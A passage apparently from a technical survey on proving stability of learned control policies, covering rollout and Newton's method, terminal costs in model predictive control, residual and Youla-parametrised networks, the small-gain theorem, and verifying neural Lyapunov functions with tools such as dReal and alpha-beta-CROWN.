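The proof needs the exact value function of the base policy, V_π. A program can compute it by simulating the policy from each state that the search reaches, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this takes a simulator that can start from any state. The survey also notes that the guarantee of improvement does not extend to an arbitrary W. Strictly speaking, the guarantee therefore does not cover a network trained to predict V_π.

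Bertsekas calls a policy stable if its total cost is finite from every state, but he warns that this definition may not be meaningful with discounting. A discounted cost can be finite even while the state grows, as happens in the doubling system. The policy improvement step at γ = 0.2 in the previous section, which lowered the cost but made the loop unstable, was a one-step rollout from the halving policy. Longer lookahead makes the state grow faster here, because it moves the policy towards an unstable optimum. The growth per step is 19% with one step of lookahead, 31% with two and 36% with three. Even at γ = 1, a finite cost gives no information about deviations that the cost does not penalise.

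### Newton's method and the length of the lookahead

Bertsekas argues that one step of rollout gets so close to the optimum because one-step lookahead is a step of Newton's method, the standard procedure for solving an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent.

In the doubling system without discounting, the policy u = -ax has a cost p·x², where p solves

p = (2 - a)²·p + 1 + a².

The right-hand side is a straight line in p, with one line for each a. The lowest line at each p traces out the curve

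F(p) = 1 + 4p/(1 + p),

and the Bellman equation is p = F(p), with the solution 4.2361. Given a terminal value p·x², one-step lookahead chooses the a whose line is lowest at that p. This line touches the curve there, so it is the tangent. The true cost of the lookahead policy is the point at which its line satisfies the equation above, and this is exactly the point that Newton's method computes. At p = 4.333, the curve has height 4.25 and slope 0.141, and solving with the tangent gives 4.2364. Near the solution, the error after a Newton step is proportional to the square of the error before it. Bertsekas extends the argument to nonlinear systems, where the Bellman equation takes the place of the curve and a generalised version of Newton's method applies.

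Newton's method can fail when it starts far from the solution. With terminal value p·x², one-step lookahead gives

x_next = 2x/(1 + p),

which is stable only for p above 1. At p = 0.5 the state grows by a third per step. The tangent's solution is then about -1.86, which is impossible as a total cost.

Each additional step of lookahead moves the starting point of the Newton step by applying F to p once more. With two steps, the starting point is 1 + 4p/(1 + p), which exceeds 1 for every positive p, so every positive terminal value gives a stable loop. At p = 0, the starting points for one-, two- and three-step lookahead are 0, 1 and 3. Two-step lookahead then gives x_next = x, so the state never approaches zero, and three-step lookahead gives x_next = 0.5x, the halving policy again. The table lists the cost coefficient of the resulting policy.

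| Terminal value | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unstable | Does not converge | 4.333 |
| 0.5x² | Unstable | 4.625 | 4.244 |
| 2x² | 5.000 | 4.250 | 4.2364 |
| 10x² | 4.453 | 4.240 | 4.2362 |

Overestimates do little damage here. A terminal value of 10x² is more than twice the true one, but with one step of lookahead it raises the cost by only 5%, because the curve F is flat at large p. The Lyapunov condition, p ≥ F(p), holds only when p is at least the true value, 4.236. It therefore doesn't establish stability for p between 1 and 4.236, although the loop is stable there too.

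The extra steps work by contraction, as the economics survey stresses, and are not extra Newton steps. Near the solution in this example, each one shrinks the error in the terminal value about sevenfold. Simulating a stable policy for a few steps after the search can have the same effect with less computation. With a terminal value of 0, a single simulated step of the halving policy raises the starting point to 3.25, and one-step lookahead is then stable. Bertsekas concludes that the first step of the search has to be accurate, because it is the Newton step, but that a designer can simplify the later ones, for instance by replacing random disturbances with their averages.

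### The proof for model predictive control

So far the search could choose any action. With limits on states and actions, a plan can satisfy the limits now but lead to a state from which no plan satisfies them. This happens to a one-step planner at state 2 in the earlier example with the limits |u| ≤ 1 and |x| ≤ 3.

The standard remedy is a terminal set S, in which every plan must end, together with a terminal value W that matches it. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, states the requirement. The set S must lie within the state limits, and for every x in S some allowed action u must satisfy both

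f(x, u) ∈ S and W(f(x, u)) ≤ W(x) - c(x, u).

Suppose the best plan from the current state x_0 is u_0, …, u_(N-1), ending at x_N in S. The controller applies u_0, and if the model is exact, the system moves to the predicted state x_1. The controller can then build a new plan without any search by dropping u_0, keeping u_1, …, u_(N-1), and appending an action u that satisfies the two requirements at x_N. The kept actions respect the limits as they did in the old plan, and the appended action keeps the final state in S. Therefore, if an allowed plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility.

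The same plan bounds the cost. Let V_N(x) be the cost of the best N-step plan from x, including the terminal value. Relative to the old plan, the new one saves c(x_0, u_0) and W(x_N), and it adds c(x_N, u) and W(f(x_N, u)). By the second requirement, the additions are no larger than W(x_N). The best plan from x_1 is at least as good as this candidate, so

V_N(x_1) ≤ V_N(x_0) - c(x_0, u_0).

V_N is then a Lyapunov function if the step cost grows with the distance from the target and V_N is small near it. The region of attraction includes every state from which an allowed plan exists. Predictive safety filters use the same shifted plan.

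For the doubling system with |u| ≤ 1, the halving policy respects the action limit as long as |x| ≤ 2/3. We can use this interval as the terminal set, with W = 4.333x². The next state lies within |x| ≤ 1/3, and W falls by 3.25x², which is exactly the cost of the step. An N-step plan can reach the set from any state with

|x| ≤ 1 - 1/(3·2^N).

One step of planning extends the certified region from 0.667 to 0.833, and five steps extend it to 0.990, just short of the limit of 1 for any policy.

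Many practical controllers omit the terminal set and terminal value. V_N then need not fall by the full step cost, but Grüne shows that a long enough plan still ensures stability and gives a formula for a sufficient length. For the doubling system without limits, the formula guarantees stability for plans of six or more steps, although three are enough. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026) uses a finite-tail cost as the terminal value. Its proof identifies an invariant region where the optimal cost is a Lyapunov function, without imposing a terminal set on the search.

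### When the terminal value is learned

A learned W will rarely satisfy the second requirement exactly. If it fails by at most ε, so that W(f(x, u)) ≤ W(x) - c(x, u) + ε, the proof still shows that V_N falls wherever the step cost exceeds ε. Closer to the target, where the step cost is at most ε, the proof no longer guarantees that V_N falls, and the state may settle away from the target.

If training shifts the minimum of the doubling system's value function from 0 to 0.1, so that W = 4.236(x - 0.1)², the state settles at 0.131 under one-step lookahead instead of at 0. It settles at 0.050 with two steps and 0.019 with three. The loop converges in each case, but it is unstable by Bertsekas's definition because holding the state away from 0 adds cost at every step, which makes the total cost infinite.

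*Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (Jordana, Kleff and colleagues, 2025) guards against this error by adding a term to the training loss that pushes W towards zero at the target. The method trains W by value iteration without discounting, solving a short planning problem from each sampled state and fitting a network to the resulting costs. On a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it in one swing, the cost of a run was 4.57 with one step of lookahead, 4.50 with ten and 4.41 with twenty. This fall in cost with longer lookahead is consistent with the theory, but the differences are small and the figures don't measure stability.

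They also tested an industrial arm that had to move between two points on either side of a rod. Without a terminal value, the planner got stuck trying to pass under the rod. With the learned W, the arm went over the top, even though this initially raised its cost. When the experimenters turned the rod to angles outside the training data, the arm sometimes failed to get around it but still avoided hitting it, because the planner enforced the distance limits separately from W. This is a good argument for keeping safety constraints separate from the terminal value, since an unreliable W disrupted convergence but left safety largely intact.

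Jordana and colleagues describe their controller as globally stable, but the supporting theorem assumes the exact value function. They leave open whether value iteration converges with a neural network and whether the stability guarantee would hold with discounting.

Another approach is to train the network to satisfy the stability conditions directly. In *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* (2025), the terminal function is a sum of squares of network outputs, so it cannot be negative. The training loss penalises violations of the remaining conditions. A low loss on sampled states does not guarantee that the conditions hold between them, so a proof would need a separate check of the network.

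When the terminal value W is poor, Bertsekas recommends either a more powerful network or a longer lookahead, but designers of real-time systems often want a short lookahead. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) argues that a few steps are enough if W is reasonable, since the remaining error falls sharply with each step. For a truck in traffic, though, even a short lookahead depends on predicting what other drivers will do.

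### When the model or the search is wrong

Lookahead corrects the terminal value by relying on the model, so more lookahead can make control worse when the model is bad. Suppose the planner uses the model x_next = 2x + u, but the true coefficient of x is 2.7, and the terminal value is 10x². One-step lookahead gives u = -1.82x, and the real system follows x_next = 0.88x, which is stable. Two-step lookahead gives u = -1.65x, which is closer to optimal for the model, but the real state grows by 5% per step.

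Experiments with noisy predictions showed a similar trade-off. *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) measured regret, the extra cost compared with the best actions in hindsight. With accurate predictions, longer plans generally had lower regret. At a noise strength of 1.0, regret was lowest with 20-step plans, and it fluctuated and rose as plans grew from 30 to 100 steps.

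Theory had pointed the same way. The stability bounds in *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (2024), by Liu, Shi and De Schutter, tolerate less and less model error as the plan gets longer. Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, show that this decline is not inevitable. If the planned loop is stable, it damps the effect of early prediction errors, so they need not accumulate. Their theorem covers planning without a terminal value, and guarantees exponential stability on the real system if

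B·κ(model error) + B(1 - γ) + B²·e^(-N/B) < 1.

Here B bounds the ratio between the optimal total cost and the cost of the current state, and κ is an increasing function that is zero for a perfect model. Model error, discounting and a short plan all count toward the same limit, and a bound on κ holds for every N. The model error must shrink in proportion to the state and action, so the model must be exact at the target.

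The condition is strict. In the doubling system, where B is 4.236, it requires plans of 13 steps even with a perfect model and no discounting, although three steps suffice. Moldenhauer and colleagues' example is an inverted pendulum whose model differs from the real dynamics only by the rounding of a good numerical integrator, a relative error of about 1.5 in a million. Their bound guarantees stability for all plans of 45 steps or more, whereas the earlier bound covers only a narrow range of lengths. Discounting at 0.95 uses up almost half the budget in this example, but it also reduces κ, and on balance the tolerable model error rises. Models learned from robot data will usually have errors many times larger than the pendulum model's, so the theorem is of little help for them. Moldenhauer and colleagues say their bounds may be "fairly conservative" and plan to tighten them.

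When a model is learned from finite data, the bound on its error may hold only with some probability. *Learning to control switching nonlinear systems with Koopman operator regression* (2026) uses such a bound to show that, with probability 1 - δ, the planning cost falls at each step by a fraction of the step cost, up to a constant that depends on the model error. As with an imperfect terminal value, this result ensures a decrease only where the step cost is large enough.

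Rollout still works well after the system changes if the planner's model is updated to match. Suppose the factor in the doubling system rises to 2.4 and the planner updates its model but keeps the halving policy as its base. The base policy now costs 17.1x², one-step rollout costs 6.25x², and the new optimum is 5.93x². Bertsekas reports the same pattern in a similar one-dimensional example. But at a factor of 2.5 or more, the old base policy no longer converges and its cost is infinite, so rollout no longer has a usable base policy.

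The proofs also assume that the search finds the best plan. The argument for model predictive control can be relaxed if the controller starts from the shifted plan and replaces it only with an allowed plan of lower cost, because this preserves the decrease in cost. But the solver still has to return an allowed plan. Jordana and colleagues stopped their solver after at most six iterations and recorded small violations of the distance limits. The arm did not hit anything, because they had modelled it as slightly thicker than it was. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists incomplete solves, disturbances, estimation errors and changing limits among the cases that need additional analysis.

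Some systems are too fast for any search at run time. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, train a network to imitate the planner and then run the network alone. Before training, they set the largest imitation error the design can tolerate and tighten the planner's limits so that an error of that size cannot violate the original limits or destabilise the loop. They then alternate between training and testing until the network passes. Because the test is statistical, the stability guarantee depends on an error bound that holds only probabilistically.

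## Policies whose structure makes them stable for every setting of their parameters

Designers can choose a policy class before training so that every policy in it keeps the closed loop stable. Reinforcement learning can then search the class freely, and the resulting policy keeps the loop stable even if training stops early or goes badly. A network that imitates a planner, by contrast, has to be tested after training and may fail.

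For the doubling system, x_next = 2x + u, one such class is

u = -(2 - λ)x, where λ = exp(-exp(μ)).

The closed loop x_next = λx converges for every real μ because λ always lies between 0 and 1, so the cost no longer has to encode stability. With a cost of x² + u² per step and no discounting, μ ≈ -0.04 gives the optimal policy, u = -1.62x. A cost of u² alone made the unstable policy u = 0 optimal earlier, but within this class the best policy for that cost is the halving policy, u = -1.5x.

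The guarantee comes from the factor 2 in the formula, not from the training method, and the designer had to know that factor. For a network with thousands of weights controlling a nonlinear system, no such simple formula exists, and most designs start from a controller that already works.

### A limited correction to a stabilising controller

Residual reinforcement learning trains a network to add a correction d to an existing controller's output. With the halving policy as the base, u = -1.5x + d and x_next = 0.5x + d. If the network's last layer limits |d| to 0.1, the earlier input-to-state bound for wind gusts applies, with d in place of the wind. Whatever the network's weights, the state's distance from zero is at most 0.2 plus a term that halves at every step.

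This guarantees that the state stays bounded, but not that it converges to zero. Suppose training produces d = 0.8x, clipped to ±0.1. Near zero, x_next = 0.5x + 0.8x = 1.3x, so the network has made the equilibrium unstable, and every positive starting state approaches 0.2. Convergence to zero is restored if the limit on d shrinks with the state, so that |d| ≤ m|x| with m below 0.5. Then |x_next| is at most (0.5 + m)|x|, which is smaller than |x| whenever x is nonzero.

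*Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) uses the same split between a stabilising input and a "boosting" input of limited size. The newest hardware test comes from Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*. Their base is a model predictive controller for a six-joint arm, together with an observer that estimates outside forces so that the controller can cancel them. The network adds torques to cancel what the observer misses. With x for the tracking error and V for the planner's optimal cost, they assume that

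V(x_next) - V(x) ≤ -c|x|² + b·|e|,

where e is the disturbance that nothing has cancelled. They then limit the network's output to

|d| ≤ (c/b)·(|x|² - r²),

and to zero once |x| is below a chosen radius r. Provided that the disturbance left over by the observer is at most (c/b)r², even a network that always pushes in the wrong direction cannot make V rise outside that radius.

The exact limit was too tight to use. With c = 9.65, b = 2.02 and r = 0.05, it allows about 0.04 N·m of torque at an error of 0.1, while the disturbances can be on the order of 1 N·m. Kim and colleagues therefore multiply the limit by 3.5 and cap it at 3 N·m. By their formula, √(r² + 3b/c), this increases the radius from 0.05 to about 0.79. That figure holds only if the leftover disturbances are below about 0.012 N·m, so the proven radius is even larger for the disturbances in the experiment. The values of c and b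 are also 10th and 90th percentiles from simulation, respectively, rather than worst-case bounds.

On the real arm, with a 500 g weight attached and oscillating disturbances, adding the network to the controller reduced the average tracking error over ten trials from 25.68 to 18.54 mm on a circle and from 27.77 to 23.12 mm on a figure-eight. When Kim and colleagues replaced the network with an adversarial policy that pushed in the same direction as the disturbance, the limit kept the error bounded. Without the limit, the error grew far beyond that of the base controller. However, the proof gives little indication of how large the error will be in millimetres.

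### The small-gain theorem

The condition m < 0.5 is a case of the small-gain theorem. Write ‖y‖ for the square root of the sum of squares of a signal over all time steps. A system with input u and output y has gain at most γ if

‖y‖ ≤ γ‖u‖ + β,

where β depends only on the starting state. Now connect a system with gain γ₁ to a controller with gain γ₂ that reads y and produces u. Substituting one inequality into the other gives

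‖y‖ ≤ γ₁γ₂‖y‖ + β₁ + γ₁β₂.

If γ₁γ₂ is below 1, then ‖y‖ ≤ (β₁ + γ₁β₂)/(1 - γ₁γ₂). The sum of squares of y is therefore finite, so y converges to zero. In the halving loop, the gain from the correction to the state is 2, the same factor as in the bound for gusts, so the correction's gain must stay below 0.5 to keep the product below 1.

The theorem's condition does not depend on the direction of the correction, so it rules out some stable loops. For example, the correction d = -x gives the stable loop x_next = -0.5x, but the correction's gain of 1 is too large to satisfy the condition. This restriction can raise the control cost substantially when the base controller is weak. With u = -1.1x as the base, the loop x_next = 0.9x + d has a gain of 10, so the correction's gain must stay below 0.1. A correction proportional to the state can then move the controller no further than u = -1.2x, which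 has a cost of 6.8x², compared with 4.24x² for the optimum. Without a base controller, the doubling system has no finite gain, so the theorem does not apply.

To use the theorem in training, a designer needs networks that respect a gain bound for every setting of their weights. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, supply a broad class of them. A recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, has an internal state q that serves as memory. Leaving out constant terms, it computes its output u from its input y by

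q_next = A·q + B₁·σ(v) + B₂·y,

v = C₁·q + D₁₁·σ(v) + D₁₂·y,

u = C₂·q + D₂₁·σ(v) + D₂₂·y,

where σ is an activation function with a slope between 0 and 1. Since v appears on both sides of its own equation, the network generally has to solve for it at every step, which explains the word "equilibrium". An explicit formula converts any list of real numbers into matrices for which the network is a contraction and, if the designer wants, has a Lipschitz bound of γ. This is a gain bound on differences: it limits how much the output changes when the input changes. The class includes all stable linear systems and all deep feedforward networks.

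Solving for v can be slow in large networks. Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026), in *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, avoid this step by stacking linear filters and nonlinear layers with known gain bounds, and scaling the last layer so that the total gain is at most γ. The formula λ = exp(-exp(μ)), with a rotation added, keeps the filters stable. In simulation, such a controller steered four wheeled robots to their goals without hitting obstacles or each other. Zakwan and colleagues put the gain of the robots at 18.573 and kept the controller's gain just below 1/18.573, or about 0.054. They see no "appreciable loss of expressivity" from this bound, but the simulation includes no unconstrained controller for comparison. In the robot model as printed, a robot that moves once and stops stays displaced forever, which gives an infinite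 sum of squares, so the gain of 18.573 presumably refers to robots with some stabilising feedback.

Finding the system's gain is often the hardest step. Simulations give only a lower bound on the gain, but the theorem needs an upper bound, as Zakwan and colleagues point out. For the network, a designer can also train an ordinary one and compute its Lipschitz bound afterwards. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses such a bound in a small-gain test whose size does not depend on the network's depth. *Neural-ESO* (2026), which combines a network with an observer and proves boundedness, treats the Lipschitz constant as an adjustable parameter that trades expressiveness against robustness.

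### The Youla parametrisation

Much of this caution becomes unnecessary if the network reads something other than the state. The Youla parametrisation, which control theorists first developed for linear systems, gives it only the part of the state that a model failed to predict. Let f be a model of the system together with its base controller. At each step the policy computes

ŵ_k = x_k - f(x_(k-1), d_(k-1)),

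and the network M turns the history of these errors into the correction d_k. If the model is exact, ŵ_k is the true disturbance w_k, whatever the network did before. The network's output never comes back to its input, so there is no loop through the network that could become unstable. A stable M turns disturbances that die out into corrections that die out, and the stabilised system turns those into states that die out.

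The doubling system shows how much freedom this structure gives. Adding the correction d = 5x to the halving policy gives x_next = 5.5x, which diverges. If d is instead 5 times the prediction error, with the starting state counted as the first disturbance, the policy is still bad but it is stable. From x_0 = 1, the correction is 5 and the next state is 5.5. The model predicted 5.5, so the error is zero, the correction stops, and the state halves at every step from then on.

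Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, prove this for nonlinear systems that are stable or that a base controller has stabilised, and call the method performance boosting. For systems that are already stable, they also prove the converse, that every stabilising policy has this form. The mapping from each sequence of disturbances to the actions the policy produces can be used as M, and it is stable because the policy is stabilising.

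In practice M is usually a REN. Wang and Manchester (2021) introduced this combination in *Youla-REN*. In *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021) proved that it can approximate any nonlinear controller that stabilises a linear system in the strict sense of contraction. They also trained it by reinforcement learning with random search, and the loop stayed stable throughout. The network can be small, such as the one with 896 parameters in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025).

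If the sensors measure only part of the state, an observer has to make the prediction. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *React to Surprises* that contraction can then fail for nonlinear systems. Their counterexample is x_next = 0.5|x| + u + w, with an observer that runs the same equation without w and a network that outputs min(2.5 - 5ŵ, 0), where ŵ is the gap between measurement and prediction. Under a constant disturbance of 2, runs from two starting states never converge to each other. The absolute value makes the prediction error depend on past actions, which restores the feedback loop. The state still stays bounded because the error has a bound that doesn't depend on the actions. Barbara and colleagues prove more generally that trajectories with the same inputs end up within a tube whose width is proportional to the disturbance.

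A wrong model also brings the loop back. Suppose the true factor in the doubling system is 2.1. The base loop is then x_next = 0.6x + d, the model predicts 0.5x + d, and the prediction error is 0.1x even without any disturbance. Multiplying it by 5 gives

x_(k+1) = 0.6x_k + 0.5x_(k-1),

which grows by about 7% per step. Furieri and colleagues use a small-gain argument to show that the loop is stable if

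gain of M < 1/[gain of the model error × (gain of the system + 1)].

Here the right-hand side is 1/(0.1 × 3.5), or about 2.9, while the loop stays stable for any positive multiple below 4. With a true factor of 2.01 the limit rises to 33, and with an exact model there is no limit. If the correction reads the state directly, the limit stays near 0.5 even with a better model.

### Tests against other policies

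Barbara and colleagues compared a Youla-REN with a REN that reads the raw measurements, both added to the same base controller. The task was to control a linear system using noisy measurements, and the optimal controller for this system is close to instability. Over ten random seeds, the Youla-REN converged smoothly to nearly the optimal cost, while the other policies never came close. Some of these scored better than the base controller over the 100-second training runs but proved unstable in longer tests.

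In a second task, a cart had to balance a pole with an unknown mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. An LSTM (a standard recurrent network) added to the base controller became unstable with light poles in tests longer than the training runs. A Youla-REN with a gain bound was stable over the whole range, and its performance was close to that of a steady-state controller that knew the mass. The gain-bounded network performed much worse when it took the raw measurements as input instead of the prediction errors. The measurements react much more strongly to the network's actions, so the small-gain condition required a much tighter gain bound.

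Furieri and colleagues trained a controller for two simulated vehicles that had to reach targets without colliding. The base controller reached the targets but let the vehicles collide. The trained controller avoided collisions in the test runs, and versions from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through training all reached the targets. The trained controller also remained stable when the vehicles were 10% lighter or heavier than in the model. They observed this last result but did not prove it, since they did not check the gain condition, which requires a bound on the model error.

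A stable class does not enforce limits on the state. When Furieri and colleagues added a limit on how far the vehicles may overshoot, the trained policy violated it 67.49% of the time. Adding a penalty for violations to the training objective reduced this to 5.43%. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) builds some limits into the class itself. Every policy in the class keeps a set of tracking errors invariant, provided that the reference trajectory is smooth enough.

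### What has to exist before training

All of these constructions except the first formula need a system that is already stable or a controller that stabilises it. For a complicated robot, a controller that works from every starting state is rarely available. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback* (Furieri, 2026) requires only a linear controller that stabilises the linear approximation of the system near the target, which engineers can routinely compute. Every controller that achieves exponential convergence near the target is the sum of such a linear feedback and the output of a stable dynamical system, which can be a network. The policy still contains the nonlinear model, and the theorem guarantees only that a region of attraction exists, so training could shrink that region to almost nothing.

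The claim to cover all stabilising controllers may also not hold in practice. *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that a network of finite size may miss some of them, perhaps including the best one, although every policy it does represent is stable.

Finally, the theorems assume that the weights stay fixed while the system runs. An algorithm that updates them during operation switches from one stable loop to another, and doing this rapidly can cause instability. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) gives conditions on the gains under which such updates keep the system stable, but leaves their use in reinforcement learning to future work.

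## Finding and checking a Lyapunov function for a neural policy

Policies that are stable by construction need a good model or a stabilising controller before training starts, and many policies are trained without either. To prove that such a policy is stable, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V for the finished closed loop, or train one together with the policy. For most nonlinear systems nobody can derive V by hand, so researchers use a second neural network as V and fit its weights with ordinary machine learning. Training can only visit finitely many states, but V has to decrease at every state in a region, so researchers still have to prove that the fitted V does so.

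### Training on counterexamples

Half of the Lyapunov conditions can be built into the network. If N is any network, the function

V(x) = |N(x) - N(0)| + 0.01·|x|²

is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, whatever the weights. Training then has to deal only with the decrease condition, for instance by minimising

max(0, V(x_next) - (1 - κ)V(x))

over a set of sample states. The loss is zero when V falls by at least the fraction κ at each of them. The usual procedure is a loop:

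1. Adjust the weights of V, and often those of the policy, until the loss on the current samples is close to zero.
2. Search the region for a state where V does not fall enough. Such a state is a counterexample.
3. Add the counterexamples to the samples and train again.
4. When the search finds nothing more, run a verifier, a program that tries to prove the condition for every state in the region. If it finds a counterexample, go back to step 1.

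The search in step 2 is normally gradient ascent. It starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation.

In the doubling system x_next = 2x + u, the action is limited to the interval from -1 to 1. The policy is u = -ax clipped to that interval, and the candidate Lyapunov function is V = |x|. If training has reached a = 0.9, the state after x = 0.5 is 0.55, so V rises by 0.05 and x = 0.5 is a counterexample. A larger a reduces the loss at this state, and the next round of training raises a above 1, which removes the violation.

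Suppose a has reached 1.5 and the candidate region is |x| ≤ 1.2. For x above 2/3, the policy's output is already at its limit, and V changes by x - 1 per step. A search that starts at 0.9 moves up to 1.2 and finds a violation, because V increases by 0.2 there. No value of a can remove this violation, so the region has to shrink. A search that starts at 0.3 moves towards 0 and finds no violation. Practical searches therefore use many starting points, and even then, a search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists.

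### A policy small enough to check by hand

With a = 1.5, a neural network with two hidden neurons represents the clipped policy exactly. Write ReLU(z) for the larger of z and 0, the most common nonlinearity in neural networks. Then

u = ReLU(1 - 1.5x) - ReLU(-1.5x - 1) - 1.

Between -2/3 and 2/3 this equals -1.5x. Above 2/3 it equals -1, and below -2/3 it equals 1. The closed loop is therefore

x_next = 0.5x for |x| ≤ 2/3,

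x_next = 2x - 1 for x > 2/3, and x_next = 2x + 1 for x < -2/3.

With V = |x|, the drop V(x) - V(x_next) is 0.5|x| in the middle range and 1 - |x| outside it. The drop is positive whenever 0 < |x| < 1, so every state with |x| < 1 converges to 0. The state 1 does not move. Above 1, the distance from 1 doubles at every step, so a start at 1.01 leads to 1.02, 1.04 and 1.08, and to more than 11 after ten steps. The region of attraction is exactly |x| < 1, the largest any policy can achieve with this limit on the action.

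A verifier has to reach this conclusion by calculation. The drop shrinks to zero at 0 and 1, so a sensible proof target is the set of states with 0.01 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.99, where the smallest drop is 0.005.

### Three kinds of checker

A satisfiability solver searches the region for a state from which V does not decrease. If it can rule out every state, the condition holds. The solver dReal handles sines, exponentials and most other functions that occur in robot dynamics. It divides the region into boxes and computes the range of each expression on each box. For x between 0.5 and 0.6, the term 2x lies between 1 and 1.2 and the action between -0.9 and -0.75, so x_next lies between 0.1 and 0.45. V is at least 0.5 in this box and at most 0.45 after one step, so it decreases from every state in the box.

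This arithmetic lets the x in 2x and the x in the action take different values, which makes its bounds loose. For x between 0.5 and 0.65, its upper bound on x_next is 0.55, although the true maximum is 0.325, so the box has to be cut again. Covering the range from 0.01 to 0.99 takes 24 intervals. dReal also works with a tolerance. If it reports that no violation exists, that is a proof, but a point it reports as a violation may only be within the tolerance of one. With a tolerance of 0.01, it could report a violation at x = 0.01, where V actually falls by 0.005.

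Mixed-integer programming is exact for ReLU networks. It gives each neuron a variable b that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and h > 0, the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·b, y ≤ z - l(1 - b)

force the output y to equal ReLU(z). The solver then minimises the drop in V over all states and all patterns of active neurons. In the example, three of the four patterns can occur, and the minimum is 0.005 at |x| = 0.01. If the region extended to 1.01, the minimum would be -0.01 and the solver would return 1.01 as a counterexample. But n neurons have up to 2^n patterns, and the dynamics and V must be piecewise linear too, or the engineer must replace them with piecewise-linear approximations.

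Bound propagation, the method behind the verifier α,β-CROWN, encloses each nonlinear step between two straight lines and carries the resulting bounds through the whole expression as functions of x. Take all x from 0.01 to 0.99 at once. The second neuron is inactive throughout, and the input z = 1 - 1.5x of the first runs from 0.985 down to -0.485. Over this range, ReLU(z) lies below the line that joins its two end values, 0.670(z + 0.485). Since x_next = 2x + ReLU(z) - 1, this gives roughly

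x_next ≤ 0.995x - 0.005,

which is less than x. V = |x| would still rise if x_next were far below zero, so the proof needs a lower bound as well. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU(z). With α = 0 the bound is x_next ≥ 2x - 1, which allows a jump from 0.01 to -0.98 and proves nothing. With α = 1 it is x_next ≥ 0.5x, and the proof is complete. α,β-CROWN finds good values of α by gradient ascent. One box now does the work of 24 because the bounds keep track of x.

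When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the region, or treats a neuron's active and inactive cases separately, and recomputes the bounds for each part. This procedure is called branch and bound. β denotes the multipliers that incorporate a split's conditions into the bounds. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. The method also accepts sines and products, so the dynamics need not be piecewise linear.

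α,β-CROWN is much faster than dReal. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) extended it to continuous time, where the condition involves the gradient of V, and compared the two verifiers on the same certificates.

| System | State dimensions | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
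| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.0 s |
| Inverted pendulum, stronger motor | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Vehicle tracking a path, wider steering limit | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | No answer | 76,443 s |
| Planar quadrotor, invariance of one set only | 6 | No result given | 209,504 s |

The last two entries are about 21 hours and 2.4 days. Going from two to four dimensions raised the time by a factor of about 20,000, so although the faster method can handle more dimensions, the number is still limited.

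### From a first guarantee to larger regions

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) used this loop in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, with dReal supplying both the counterexamples and the final proof. Li and colleagues later pointed out that the policies in that work need not output the right action at the target, so the target may not be an equilibrium and the convergence guarantee is unsound. In the doubling system, a policy u = -1.5x + 0.001 settles at 0.002. V = |x| still falls at every state with |x| above 0.002, so a check that leaves out the states within 0.01 of the target passes, and the state never reaches 0. The repair is to subtract the network's own output at the target. Li and colleagues use

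u = c·tanh(N(x) - N(0) + atanh(u_e/c)),

which gives exactly the equilibrium action u_e at the target and never exceeds the limit c.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, found counterexamples with gradient search, which takes less compute than a verifier, and used α,β-CROWN for the proof after training. Their training objective maximizes the size of the set where V is below some level ρ and requires V to decrease only inside that set. The training loop still needed a good starting point, typically a linear controller or an already trained policy. The engineer also had to choose the box of training states in advance, which limited the region the method could certify.

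Li and colleagues address both problems with a theorem by the Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov. An ordinary Lyapunov function certifies some part of the region of attraction. Zubov's theorem describes a function W that marks the region exactly: W is 0 at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, and approaches 1 at its edge. One such function is

W(x) = tanh(a × total distance from the target, added up over the whole future).

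The corresponding sum for the clipped doubling system, with a = 0.5, gives W = 0.46 at x = 0.5, 0.90 at x = 0.9 and more than 0.99 at x = 0.99. For |x| ≥ 1, the sum is infinite and W is 1.

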